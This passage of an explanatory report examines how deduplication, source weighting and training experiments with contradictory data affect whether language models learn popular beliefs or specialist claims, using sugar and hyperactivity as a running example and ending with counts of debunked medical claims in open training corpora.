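**s = word sequences found in both documents ÷ word sequences found in either**

Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take far too long, so developers use MinHash, which works from a short summary of each document. Penedo and colleagues set it up for FineWeb as follows:

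1. Split each document into all its sequences of five consecutive words.
2. Run every sequence through 112 hash functions, which turn text into effectively random numbers, and record the smallest number each function produces.
3. Divide the 112 recorded numbers into 14 buckets of 8.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket.

For any one hash function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number is s. The chance that they agree on all 8 numbers in a bucket is therefore s⁸, and the chance that they agree in at least one of the 14 buckets is

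**P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴**

With s = 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.10 and (1 − s⁸)¹⁴ is about 0.23, so the chance of a match is about 77%.

| Similarity (s) | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% |

Fairly light editing can prevent deduplication from matching two copies. Replacing one word changes up to five of the five-word sequences, so if an editor replaces 20 well-spaced words in a 500-word article, the two versions share 396 of 596 sequences. Then s is about 0.66, and the chance of a match is 42%. Two parents who describe a sugar-fuelled party in their own words will share almost no sequences, so deduplication will keep both posts.

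The program then groups matching documents into clusters. If A and B both match C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. FineWeb keeps one document from each cluster, chosen at random. Adding the word "not" changes only a few sequences, so a page endorsing the sugar belief would probably share a cluster with a corrected version of itself, and FineWeb could keep the uncorrected one.

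*K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a rule better suited to specialist sources, whose guidelines change over time. The rule ranks curated sources above crawled pages, and newer documents above older ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check, run after MinHash, that counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one document into the other. This reduces false matches, but an added "not" would barely change the count.

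### Better text among the deletions

After basic filtering, FineWeb's 96 crawls contained about 36 trillion tokens. The team first deduplicated all the crawls together, working from newest to oldest and removing any document that matched one in a newer crawl. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. The team had expected higher benchmark scores, but a model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens did little better than one trained on the data before deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

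To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a crawl from late 2013, labelled 2013-48. Deduplication had kept 31 billion of the crawl's tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. The researchers read samples and found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the kept text.

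To see how this can happen, suppose each of ten crawls contains the same 100 good pages, plus 100 junk pages that appear in no other crawl. Counting repeats, the crawls hold 1,000 good pages and 1,000 junk pages. Deduplicating across all ten leaves 100 good pages and all 1,000 junk pages, so the good pages' share falls from 50% to 9%.

Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched RefinedWeb. A page that stays online can therefore appear up to 96 times, once per crawl. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that deduplicating clusters of fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. They also tried adding lighter methods after the separate deduplication, such as keeping one document per web address or one copy of each line, and all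 of them lowered the scores.

The scores came from general benchmarks, which don't measure whether the removed pages were more accurate. As with source weights, short training runs understate the effects of repetition. In the team's simulation of 100 identical crawls, a sample of 1 billion tokens contained hardly any repeated documents, while most documents in a sample of 1 trillion tokens appeared several times.

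### What a copy count can indicate

*LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an earlier model in the same series as K2-V2, mentions several sources of duplicate pages, including templates that appear millions of times, well-regarded articles that people repost, and pages that Common Crawl collects repeatedly. Reposting suggests that readers valued an article, and repeated collection suggests that someone thought a page worth keeping online. *K2-V2* recommends the number of years a document persists as a simple but effective sign of quality. But in K2-V2's data, clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually consisted of disclaimers, terms and conditions, or similar standard text.

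*xGen-small Technical Report* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Salesforce separates these signals. Its pipeline records how many crawls a document appears in, which indicates longevity, and how many web domains carry it, which indicates breadth. The developers use the copy count as one quality signal alongside several classifiers. They also keep a few variants from each cluster so they can repeat a good document in slightly different wordings. They found in their own ablations that documents with more copies were often better, but acknowledge that published evidence is limited.

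They also criticise pipelines that deliberately keep some duplicates, because this hides a weighting decision in a cleaning step. The criticism seems to apply to FineWeb, which deduplicates each crawl separately and so gives long-lived pages extra weight, though nobody set that weight.

On a question about sugar, weighting text by how long it stays online would probably favour a page that a health agency has maintained for ten years over a forum thread that disappeared after two. Weighting it by how widely it is copied would favour whatever people repost, including chain letters. Neither method measures accuracy, and a hundred copies of one author's statement may provide no more evidence than the original.

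### Deleting the copies, then repeating the survivors

K2-V2's developers removed near-copies across 99 crawls and their curated sources, then repeated each surviving web page according to how many copies of it they had found. They wanted every repetition in training to be intentional. The last column below is calculated from the published shares of the training mixture.

| Copies found | Times shown | Share of English web text in the mix |
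|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35% |
| 2–5 | 3 | 33% |
| 6–100 | 5 | 32% |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 0.6% |
| More than 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% |

The team chose these weights by judgement, helped by small experiments. The weights rise much more slowly than the number of copies, so a page with 1,000 copies gets only eight times the exposure of a page with one.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) object in *FineWeb2* that this scheme gives the highest weights to the most-copied documents, which tend to be worse. Their dataset covers more than 1,000 languages other than English. For each cluster size, they calculated the share of documents that their quality filters later removed. In French, this share was above average for pages with no copies and for pages with the most copies, and below average for those in between. Most other languages they checked showed a similar pattern.

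They used these removal rates to set the number of repetitions, a step they call rehydration. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, and any size with a removal rate above the overall average gets 1. The rest fall between, and if the interpolation is linear,

**weight = 1 + 9 × (R − r) ÷ (R − r_min)**

where r is the removal rate for that cluster size, R the overall rate and r_min the lowest rate. With R at 40% and r_min at 20%, a cluster size with a rate of 30% would get a weight of 5.5. Rehydration generally improved scores in tests on nine languages, including some where deduplication alone had barely helped.

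The objection matters less for K2-V2 than it might seem, because pages with more than 1,000 copies are a tiny part of its mix. FineWeb2's weights also depend on filters that check form, such as repeated words and line endings, so they favour clusters of well-formed pages whether or not those pages are accurate. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) instead uses each document's quality score to set how often it is repeated, which brings back the problem of what the score measures.

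### Repeated sentences and common phrases

Specialist statements often appear as quotations inside longer pages. MinHash compares whole documents, so it will usually miss a 100-word statement quoted in a 1,000-word article. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, describe a method from Tencent that counts repeated lines and sentences across the whole corpus. A passage that occurs C times and is L characters long gets this initial allowance of copies, rounded up to a whole number:

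**copies kept = 1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512)**

Passages of 512 characters or more get one copy.

| Times the passage occurs | Kept if 100 characters long | Kept if 400 characters long |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 33 | 11 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 |

The program leaves some short passages in place to avoid breaking up documents, so the final numbers can be higher. The reasoning is that a sentence repeated a few times may be a useful quotation, while one repeated hundreds of times is probably part of a template, but an agency's much-quoted conclusion would look like a template too.

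Before matching ordinary text, the program also replaces numbers with placeholders, so that pages differing only in dates or prices count as copies. This step could be worse for medical advice, because two versions of a guideline with different daily sugar limits would match, and the program would keep whichever comes first in its ordering of documents.

Wang and colleagues trained models on FineWeb-Edu after several kinds of deduplication:

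| Method | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 51.9 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 51.5 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated passage | 52.1 |
| MinHash, then exact matching of passages within separate parts of the corpus | 52.8 |
| MinHash, then the Tencent allowance | 52.9 |

MinHash removed 84% of the text and slightly lowered the score. Hugging Face had also got disappointing results from deduplicating across all crawls. The Tencent method beats the next best by only 0.1 points, which is too small to mean much. It beats keeping one copy by 0.8 points, which is better evidence that the number of copies matters.

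He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, delete nothing and give less weight to pages with common wording. A simple model estimates how probable each word is given the three before it, and the weight falls as the average probability p rises:

**weight ∝ (1 / p)^T**

He and colleagues chose T so that the most unusual pages got about ten times the weight of the most predictable ones. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 38.6% on 12 tests with this method, 37.4% with ordinary deduplication and 36.8% with neither. Unlike MinHash, this method could reduce a model's exposure to a belief that people retell in stock phrases, even if no two pages match. It could also reduce the weight of pages that use the standard phrases of medical advice, and He and colleagues did not compare the two effects.

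### One statement and a thousand stories

Suppose 1,000 parents each write, in their own words, about sugar making children hyperactive, and 200 websites reprint one agency's statement that it doesn't. Every page stays online for ten crawls. These numbers are invented to illustrate real deduplication policies.

| Policy | Stories shown | Statement shown | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 to 1 |
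| One copy per crawl (FineWeb) | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 to 1 |
| One copy overall | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| K2-V2's weights | 5,000 | 10 | 500 to 1 |

K2-V2's weights recover little of the loss, because repeated crawling gives every story ten copies and therefore a weight of 5. FineWeb2's weights could make the imbalance worse. If clusters of ten had the lowest removal rate and clusters of 2,000 had a removal rate above average, the imbalance would be 10,000 to 1.

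Removing copies of a document matters most if few other documents state the same conclusion. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models learned invented facts a little at each exposure and partly forgot them afterwards. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) links false answers to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, and questions whether deduplication always helps. It reports that repeating a small set of examples reduced such answers by up to 40%, though in fine-tuning, not pretraining.

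Deduplication would favour specialists if the roles in the example were reversed, with 200 websites reprinting one wellness article and 1,000 doctors rebutting it in their own words. Both sides reprint and retell, but institutions probably reprint more often, while the public more often retells claims in its own words. If so, deduplication usually favours the popular belief. But no study appears to have counted popular and specialist claims before and after deduplication, or tested how it changes a model's answers about them.

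### Merging texts with the same meaning

Semantic deduplication looks for documents with similar meanings, so in principle it could merge the parents' stories. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a paper on a model for manufacturing text, describes a widely used version called SemDeDup. SemDeDup uses a small language model to turn each document into an embedding, groups the embeddings into clusters, and deletes documents within each cluster that are closer together than a set distance. According to *Institutional Books* (2026), the original SemDeDup research found that removing such documents had little effect on test performance. The *Institutional Books* team nevertheless only marks duplicate paragraphs in its own collection and lets users decide whether to drop them.

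In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied semantic deduplication to a web corpus that MinHash had already cut from 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion. This removed another 19%, leaving 6.4 billion. Most of the duplicates they describe were pages built from one template, such as salary calculators for different states, and repeated crawls of pages that had changed slightly, rather than retellings of a claim.

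Matching text by embedding similarity produces many false matches. The CuraWeb team used labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate how often a match was wrong at different levels of similarity, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Deleting a document after a single match gave high error rates, so the team required several matches and gave closer ones more weight.

| Similarity | Wrong matches, single match | Wrong matches, several required |
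|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

Li and colleagues warn that a fixed cut-off tends to delete specialist documents, because texts in a technical field share so much terminology that they look alike. Two trials of sugar and behaviour with different results could score as more similar than two parents' stories about different parties. Merging the stories would probably require a cut-off well below 0.90, and most single matches are already wrong at 0.90. A rebuttal of the sugar belief also covers the same subject as an endorsement, so a loose cut-off could delete one as a copy of the other. Developers must also run every document through a neural network, which takes far more computation than hashing.

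Retellings may act as partial duplicates for larger models anyway. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) made altered versions of 1,000 web texts by translating them, dropping words or changing letters. They compared the gradients, the adjustments that training on the original and altered texts would make to a model. A text and its translation produced more similar adjustments in more capable models, while the adjustments in weaker models depended mainly on surface features such as the language.

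Their theory estimates how much independent information a set of texts provides. For n texts with one shared meaning, it gives

**effective number of texts = n ÷ (1 + ρ × (n − 1))**

where ρ is the share of the adjustment that comes from meaning rather than wording. If ρ were 0.1, a thousand retellings would provide about as much variety as ten unrelated texts. That doesn't mean the model would learn the claim only as well as from ten texts, since all thousand adjustments push it partly in the same direction. Kazdan and colleagues tested translations and damaged copies, not different people's accounts of the same belief, so how strongly a thousand separate stories reinforce one another is still unknown.

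## Experiments that train models on contradictory claims

After filtering, deduplication and weighting, a pretraining mixture still contains some pages asserting that sugar makes children hyperactive and others denying it. A model that only copied frequencies would repeat each answer as often as it appeared in the data. Three teams tested what else affects a model's answers by training models on deliberately contradictory data. The first varied the style of the documents, the second varied the past reliability of their source, and the third varied whether the false answers followed a rule. The first two teams fine-tuned existing models on small datasets and the third trained small models from scratch, so none of them observed a large model's pretraining.

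### Formal prose against casual prose

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each one two contradictory sets of biographical facts. To compare newspapers with social media, they used templates from GPT-4 to put one set into five biographies written like newspaper articles and the other into five written like social media posts. Both versions appeared equally often, and the model's earlier training data contained nothing about these people.

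The team fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on the biographies. For each fact, they then compared the probabilities the model gave to two short, plain sentences, one for each version:

**preference score for style A = share of tests in which A's version gets the higher probability**

A score of 50% means no preference.

| Favoured style, if any | Compared with | Preference score |
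|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports | Novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific reports | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspapers | Scientific reports | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novels | 50.2% |

The model favoured formal over casual writing but did not distinguish between scientists' prose and journalists'. If this holds for real text, a report of the blinded sugar trials has an advantage over a parent's post, but none over a newspaper feature that repeats the myth.

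The averages hide large differences between facts. Newspapers beat social media in 77.6% of tests on birth dates but only 52.5% of tests on employers. Without birth dates, the average falls from 60.7% to 56.5%. The score also counts a version as a full win even if it is only very slightly more probable.

Li and colleagues checked whether newspapers won only because the test sentences resembled newspaper prose. They rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, and newspapers still beat novels, with a score of 64.8%. In a separate experiment without contradictions, the model also learned facts faster from text in newspaper and scientific styles.

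Other models showed the same preference for newspapers over social media, but to different degrees. The score was 77.3% for Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, and 57.2% and 60.1% for two Chinese models tested in Chinese. Within the Pythia family, the preference grew with model size. Classifiers such as FineWeb-Edu's already favour encyclopaedic prose, so formal writers may benefit both when the filter selects pages and when the model learns from them.

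### Trust that comes from agreement

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the data, and then learn more readily from those kinds. To test this, they needed sources with no reputation, so they invented two groups of newspaper names and began each biography with "According to" and one of the names. The experiment worked as follows:

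1. For some of the people, they included one biography from a group A newspaper and a contradictory one from a group B newspaper.
2. They added biographies of the same people that named no source. Of these, m supported group A's version and n supported group B's.
3. For the remaining people, they included only the two contradictory biographies, with nothing to support either.
4. After fine-tuning, they measured which version the model favoured for the remaining people.

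When m and n were equal, the preference score stayed close to 50%. When most of the unsourced biographies supported group A, the score rose, even though no other document mentioned the people in the test. The model had carried over group A's record of agreement from one set of people to another.

Another version used a less obvious label. Every biography cited the same invented publication, *Global News*, with a volume number below 1,000 for group A and above 1,000 for group B. The model still came to favour the group that agreed with the majority, although it had to compare numbers to tell the groups apart.

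The same method could remove or reverse a preference the model acquired in pretraining. LLaMA-2-7B normally favoured newspapers over novels. This preference disappeared after fine-tuning on data in which the two styles had equal support. When nine biographies supported the novels' version for every one that supported the newspapers', the model favoured novels.

Agreement with the majority is a reasonable guide to reliability when most of the text is right. It also helps specialists somewhat on questions where they are outnumbered. Medical journals agree with other text on thousands of uncontroversial points, such as what the kidneys do, and this might lead a model to give more weight to what they report about sugar. But a source that mostly corrects popular errors would rarely agree with the majority, even if it were accurate. These are inferences from experiments on invented biographies,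 and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their explanation in pretraining.

### Random tags as a mark of reliability

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record affects how a model learns later, when nothing in the new data rewards trusting that source. They used facts about 4,000 famous people but replaced the names with random aliases. A "definition" linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra", and began with a tag, a random string of six characters. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

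1. The model trained on definitions and, as separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. With the reliable tag, the answers fitted the definition, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". With the unreliable tag, the answers fitted someone else.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. All of these definitions were correct, but this stage included no questions or answers.

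When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They ran 20 repetitions, with new tags and aliases each time, and describe the differences as "small but significant". The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

The team also included definitions with a third tag that first appeared in the second stage. The model answered direct questions about names better when the definitions had this new tag than when they had the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag. The evidence that models learn less from a source with a bad record is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn more from one with a good record.

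The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. The gap grew as the tags became more informative. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of people, the model absorbed that tag's wrong definitions more than the other tag's correct ones, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted the wrong definitions. If real pretraining works this way, a reputable source's occasional mistakes would be hard for a less reputable source to correct.

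The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. This may be partly because the task requires background knowledge. For example, detecting the conflict between a definition that names Socrates and an answer that places him in the United Kingdom requires knowing where Socrates lived. But the researchers also found a weak version of the effect in a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch on a puzzle about lists of numbers, so the effect doesn't require a large model or pretraining on language.

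They offer a partial explanation based on gradients, the adjustments each document makes to the model. After the first stage, the gradients from a definition with the reliable tag pointed in a direction more similar to those from matching questions and answers. Learning such a definition therefore also moved the model towards the right answers. They did not establish what causes this alignment. The effect weakened as they used more documents per training update, but the model's overall accuracy also fell.

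A tag counts as reliable in this experiment if its definitions help predict other text, whether or not they are true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that support from "conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings" could mislead models in the same way. For example, a parenting forum that repeats the sugar belief would help a model predict the text of other parenting forums.

### Web addresses as source labels

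Ordinary training documents carry no such tags. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for how models judge information, notes that developers usually remove information about where a text came from, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Two teams tried giving the model each text's web address.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They did not train the model to predict the domain names. For the last 10%, they used plain text so that the finished model would work without them. On 160 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, this method raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests from 55.7% to 56.7%. A model trained without domain names needed 240 billion tokens to do as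 well.

The gain was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions as answers, where the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. But ordinary models also reached 37.8% with either more data or stricter filtering, and the team trained each model only once. The addresses may have helped the model separate misconceptions from facts, but this comparison is weak evidence that they did.

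Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well on average, so the gain came mostly from marking which documents belonged together, not from the names' meaning. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups, as in the experiment with random tags. It may also simply organise its knowledge better, without learning which groups are useful. Short topic descriptions written by a language model worked about as well as addresses, which fits the second explanation, since a topic doesn't identify a reliable source.

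Users could also influence the model's answers by putting a site's address in front of a question. When the team tested this without giving the model worked examples, it scored 60.9% on a test of common sense with the address of Fact Monster, a reference site for children, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (*URLs Help, Topics Guide*, 2025) compared several kinds of label by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They labeled 90% of the documents throughout training. The table shows average scores on nine tests, with no labels in the test prompts.

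| Label during training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Only full addresses helped, and only when the prompt contained worked examples. With those examples, the model trained with full addresses matched the ordinary one after 60 billion tokens. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement Gao and colleagues had reported, perhaps because they used different data, models and test software. The quality scores did not help, even though developers use the same scores to filter pages.

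Fan and colleagues also found a way to exaggerate a label's influence on what the model writes:

**adjusted probability ∝ p(without label) × [p(with label) ÷ p(without label)]^γ**

With γ = 1 the label has its normal influence, and higher values strengthen it. Guided by a label giving the address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and the X-ray. The label made the text sound medical but did not make it accurate, since researchers in Toronto discovered insulin and Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in Würzburg.

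### Scattered errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed cues surrounding a claim, such as style and source labels, and asked whether the structure of the errors matters. He wrote 5,000 arithmetic and algebra problems and included each one twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they applied the same false rule to every problem of the same type, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

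Most earlier studies of contradictory data had checked whether a model gave the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is biased when the errors vary. Suppose a problem's wrong answer can take ten forms, all equally likely. A model that only copies frequencies gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one, so the correct answer wins every comparison although the model has no preference for truth. He therefore added up all the wrong answers that his error generator could produce:

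**correct share = p(correct) ÷ [p(correct) + sum of p(each possible wrong answer)]**

A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure (the frequency-matching baseline), however many forms the errors take. The last column below covers only problems whose correct and wrong solutions had the same length, because models tend to assign higher probability to shorter texts.

| Model size | Random errors: wins against one wrong answer | Random errors: correct share | One false rule: correct share |
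|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct answer a probability nine points above its frequency in the training data, but when the errors followed a rule, it showed no such gain. Small models spread probability over answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares for the correct answer don't mean that they favored wrong answers. In a related test, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64.1% even after training on error-free data. In a second set of data, where each problem had either a correct or a wrong solution, the correct answer's advantage over random errors appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

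The pattern held in larger models. At five sizes from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with a consistent rule. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals.

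### Why the compression explanation failed

The paper's title refers to an idea that Krestnikov could not confirm, that training favours the most compact description of the data. A true rule and a false rule are both short to describe, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. If the idea is right, training should favour the truth over random errors, but not over a simple false rule. The correct answer's advantage should also grow as the false system becomes more complicated.

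He built two experiments to show this, then withdrew both as evidence. In one, he increased the number of false rules and picked one at random for each problem. With two rules instead of one, the correct answer beat a single wrong answer 79% of the time, up from 47%, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The apparent gain came entirely from dividing the wrong answers' probability among more alternatives. In the other, he made a single false rule more complicated by having it add a number from an increasingly long table. The correct answer did better against the one wrong answer in the data, but not against all the wrong answers the rule could have produced.

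A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how the training data picked one for each problem. With random picks, the correct answer kept its advantage. When one visible digit in the problem determined the pick, so that a model could learn the pattern, the correct share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer used in the data, so they may have become less sure of it without adopting the false one.

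One consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception to the main finding. It lost to the correct answer, which had a 55.6% share in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. His results support the conclusion that most of the consistent errors he tried escaped correction, but not that all consistent errors will.

Frequency had a strong effect when the falsehood was consistent. In the smallest model, a false rule that produced 60% of the solutions won 72% of comparisons, and one that produced 80% won 90%. Random errors did less damage, even in large numbers. With four random errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

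### Institutions and repetition in a prompt

A trained model's prompt can also contain contradictory claims, for example when a search tool retrieves several documents. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or organisation. They attributed the tables to made-up governments, newspapers, individuals or social media users, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed compared with unattributed tables.

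The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. An academic title, the credential that most directly signals expertise, made only a slight difference.

Repetition could overturn this ranking, and it mattered far more than the number of people behind a claim. When Schuster and colleagues included the same social media user's table twice, every model switched from the government's answer to the user's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users increased the shift only to 34 points. When a single table named both users as its source, the shift was 6 points and the models kept the government's answer.

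Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the problem but usually didn't solve it. The researchers then fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source conflicted with a table that had no source, and preserved 72.5% of the original preference for the government source.

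These results concern text that a model reads while answering, and learning from text during training could work differently. Schuster and colleagues also used equally plausible facts in plain tables, so neither background knowledge nor style could influence the outcome, whereas both would influence the answer to a question about sugar.

### From invented facts to real beliefs

The belief that sugar gives children a burst of energy they have to run off resembles Krestnikov's consistent false rule because the wrong answers it produces agree with one another. Thousands of parents can apply this folk theory independently and reach the same conclusions, whether they are explaining a wild birthday party, predicting a difficult evening after Halloween or recommending fewer sweets for a restless child. Wrong guesses about the date of a battle, by contrast, scatter over many years. If the mathematical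 results carry over, training would help a model recover the correct date but would not help it in the same way with sugar.

The comparison is limited partly because Krestnikov's false algebra usually had no consequences outside its own type of problem, whereas a folk theory can conflict with other things a model has learned, such as how the body regulates blood sugar. When he added checks that exposed the false rule's consequences, correct answers won more often, in 60.5% of comparisons for the 86-million-parameter models. This result is tentative because he compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer. Real corpora also contain rebuttals that explain why parents see an effect, but none of the three training experiments included documents that discussed both sides.

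*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models judge ordinary factual claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The prompts contained examples with obvious answers, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between the two ways of judging, and more training did not steadily improve them. A model can therefore have the information to distinguish truth from plausibility and still not use it.

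Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, give a reason for caution about invented facts. They trained four models on contradictory statements and compared them with versions trained without the contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, which processes text in 48 successive layers, both versions grew more certain of an answer until about layer 40. The version trained on contradictions then became less certain, which suggests that it had kept both statements instead of discarding one.

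The team then tried to change the answer by copying internal activity from the version without contradictions. In Qwen3-4B, copying activity at the most effective layer changed the answer in 59% of cases for invented biographies but only 27% for facts about real subjects. The other three models showed a gap in the same direction. Contradictions that researchers plant in a model may therefore be simpler than those it acquires from the web.

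The experiments on style and on consistent errors also kept the two sides equally common in their main comparisons, and all three repeated their material over a small dataset. In a real mixture, a specialist claim may be too rare for the model to learn. Even a modest imbalance could matter if a folk theory behaves like a consistent false rule. In the invented sugar example, the popular belief still had 62% of the exposures at the end of the pipeline, close to the 60% at which the false rule won 72% of comparisons in Krestnikov's smallest model. Formal writing and a good record of agreement might make the specialists' answer more likely, but no experiment has yet tested those advantages against a more common folk theory.

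## Disputed medical claims in three open training corpora

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) examined twelve disputed or debunked medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. For each claim, they estimated how many pages in three open corpora endorse it and what share of the pages taking a side do so. They then asked models trained on those corpora about the same claims. The estimates indicate how often real web pages contradict one another, which experiments with planted contradictions can't show. No other study appears to have counted popular and specialist claims in pretraining data so directly.

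### How the count works

The corpora were C4 (about 150 billion tokens of web text), RedPajama (1.2 trillion) and Dolma (2.3 trillion). RedPajama and Dolma also contain books, code and scientific papers. Jia and colleagues reduced each claim to a pair of keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and then worked as follows:

1. They searched for every document that contained both keywords.
2. Many pages mention both words in unrelated places, so they took at most 100 documents in which the keywords were within 200 characters of each other.
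3. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear.

The support ratio is the share of endorsements among the pages that take a side:

**support ratio = supporting ÷ (supporting + opposing)**

They scaled the sample up to estimate the number of supporting pages in the whole corpus:

**supporting pages = (supporting ÷ all labelled) × (share of examined pages with the keywords close together) × (pages containing both keywords)**

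Suppose 200,000 pages contain both keywords, and the keywords are close together in half of those examined. Suppose also that GPT-4o labels 30 pages as supporting, 50 as opposing and 20 as unclear. The support ratio is then 30/80, or 37.5%, and the estimated number of supporting pages is 0.3 × 0.5 × 200,000 = 30,000.

The table shows five of the twelve claims. The opposing pages are calculated from the published ratios and counts.

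| Claim | Supporting pages in Dolma | Opposing pages in Dolma | Support ratio: Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 102,000 | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin treats Covid-19 | 27,000 | 63,000 | 30% | – | 35% |
| Fluoride in drinking water causes cancer | 5,000 | 3,200 | 61% | 75% | 56% |
| Magnets relieve arthritis | 330 | 170 | 66% | 95% | 54% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 7,900 | 4% | 4% | 10% |

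C4 has no figure for ivermectin because it predates the pandemic.

Dolma contains about 140 times as many pages blaming vaccines for autism as pages recommending magnets for arthritis. But pages that reject the vaccine claim outnumber those that endorse it by more than two to one, while pages that endorse magnets outnumber those that reject them by almost two to one. A likely reason is that health agencies and journalists rebut famous myths, but few people bother to refute magnet therapy.

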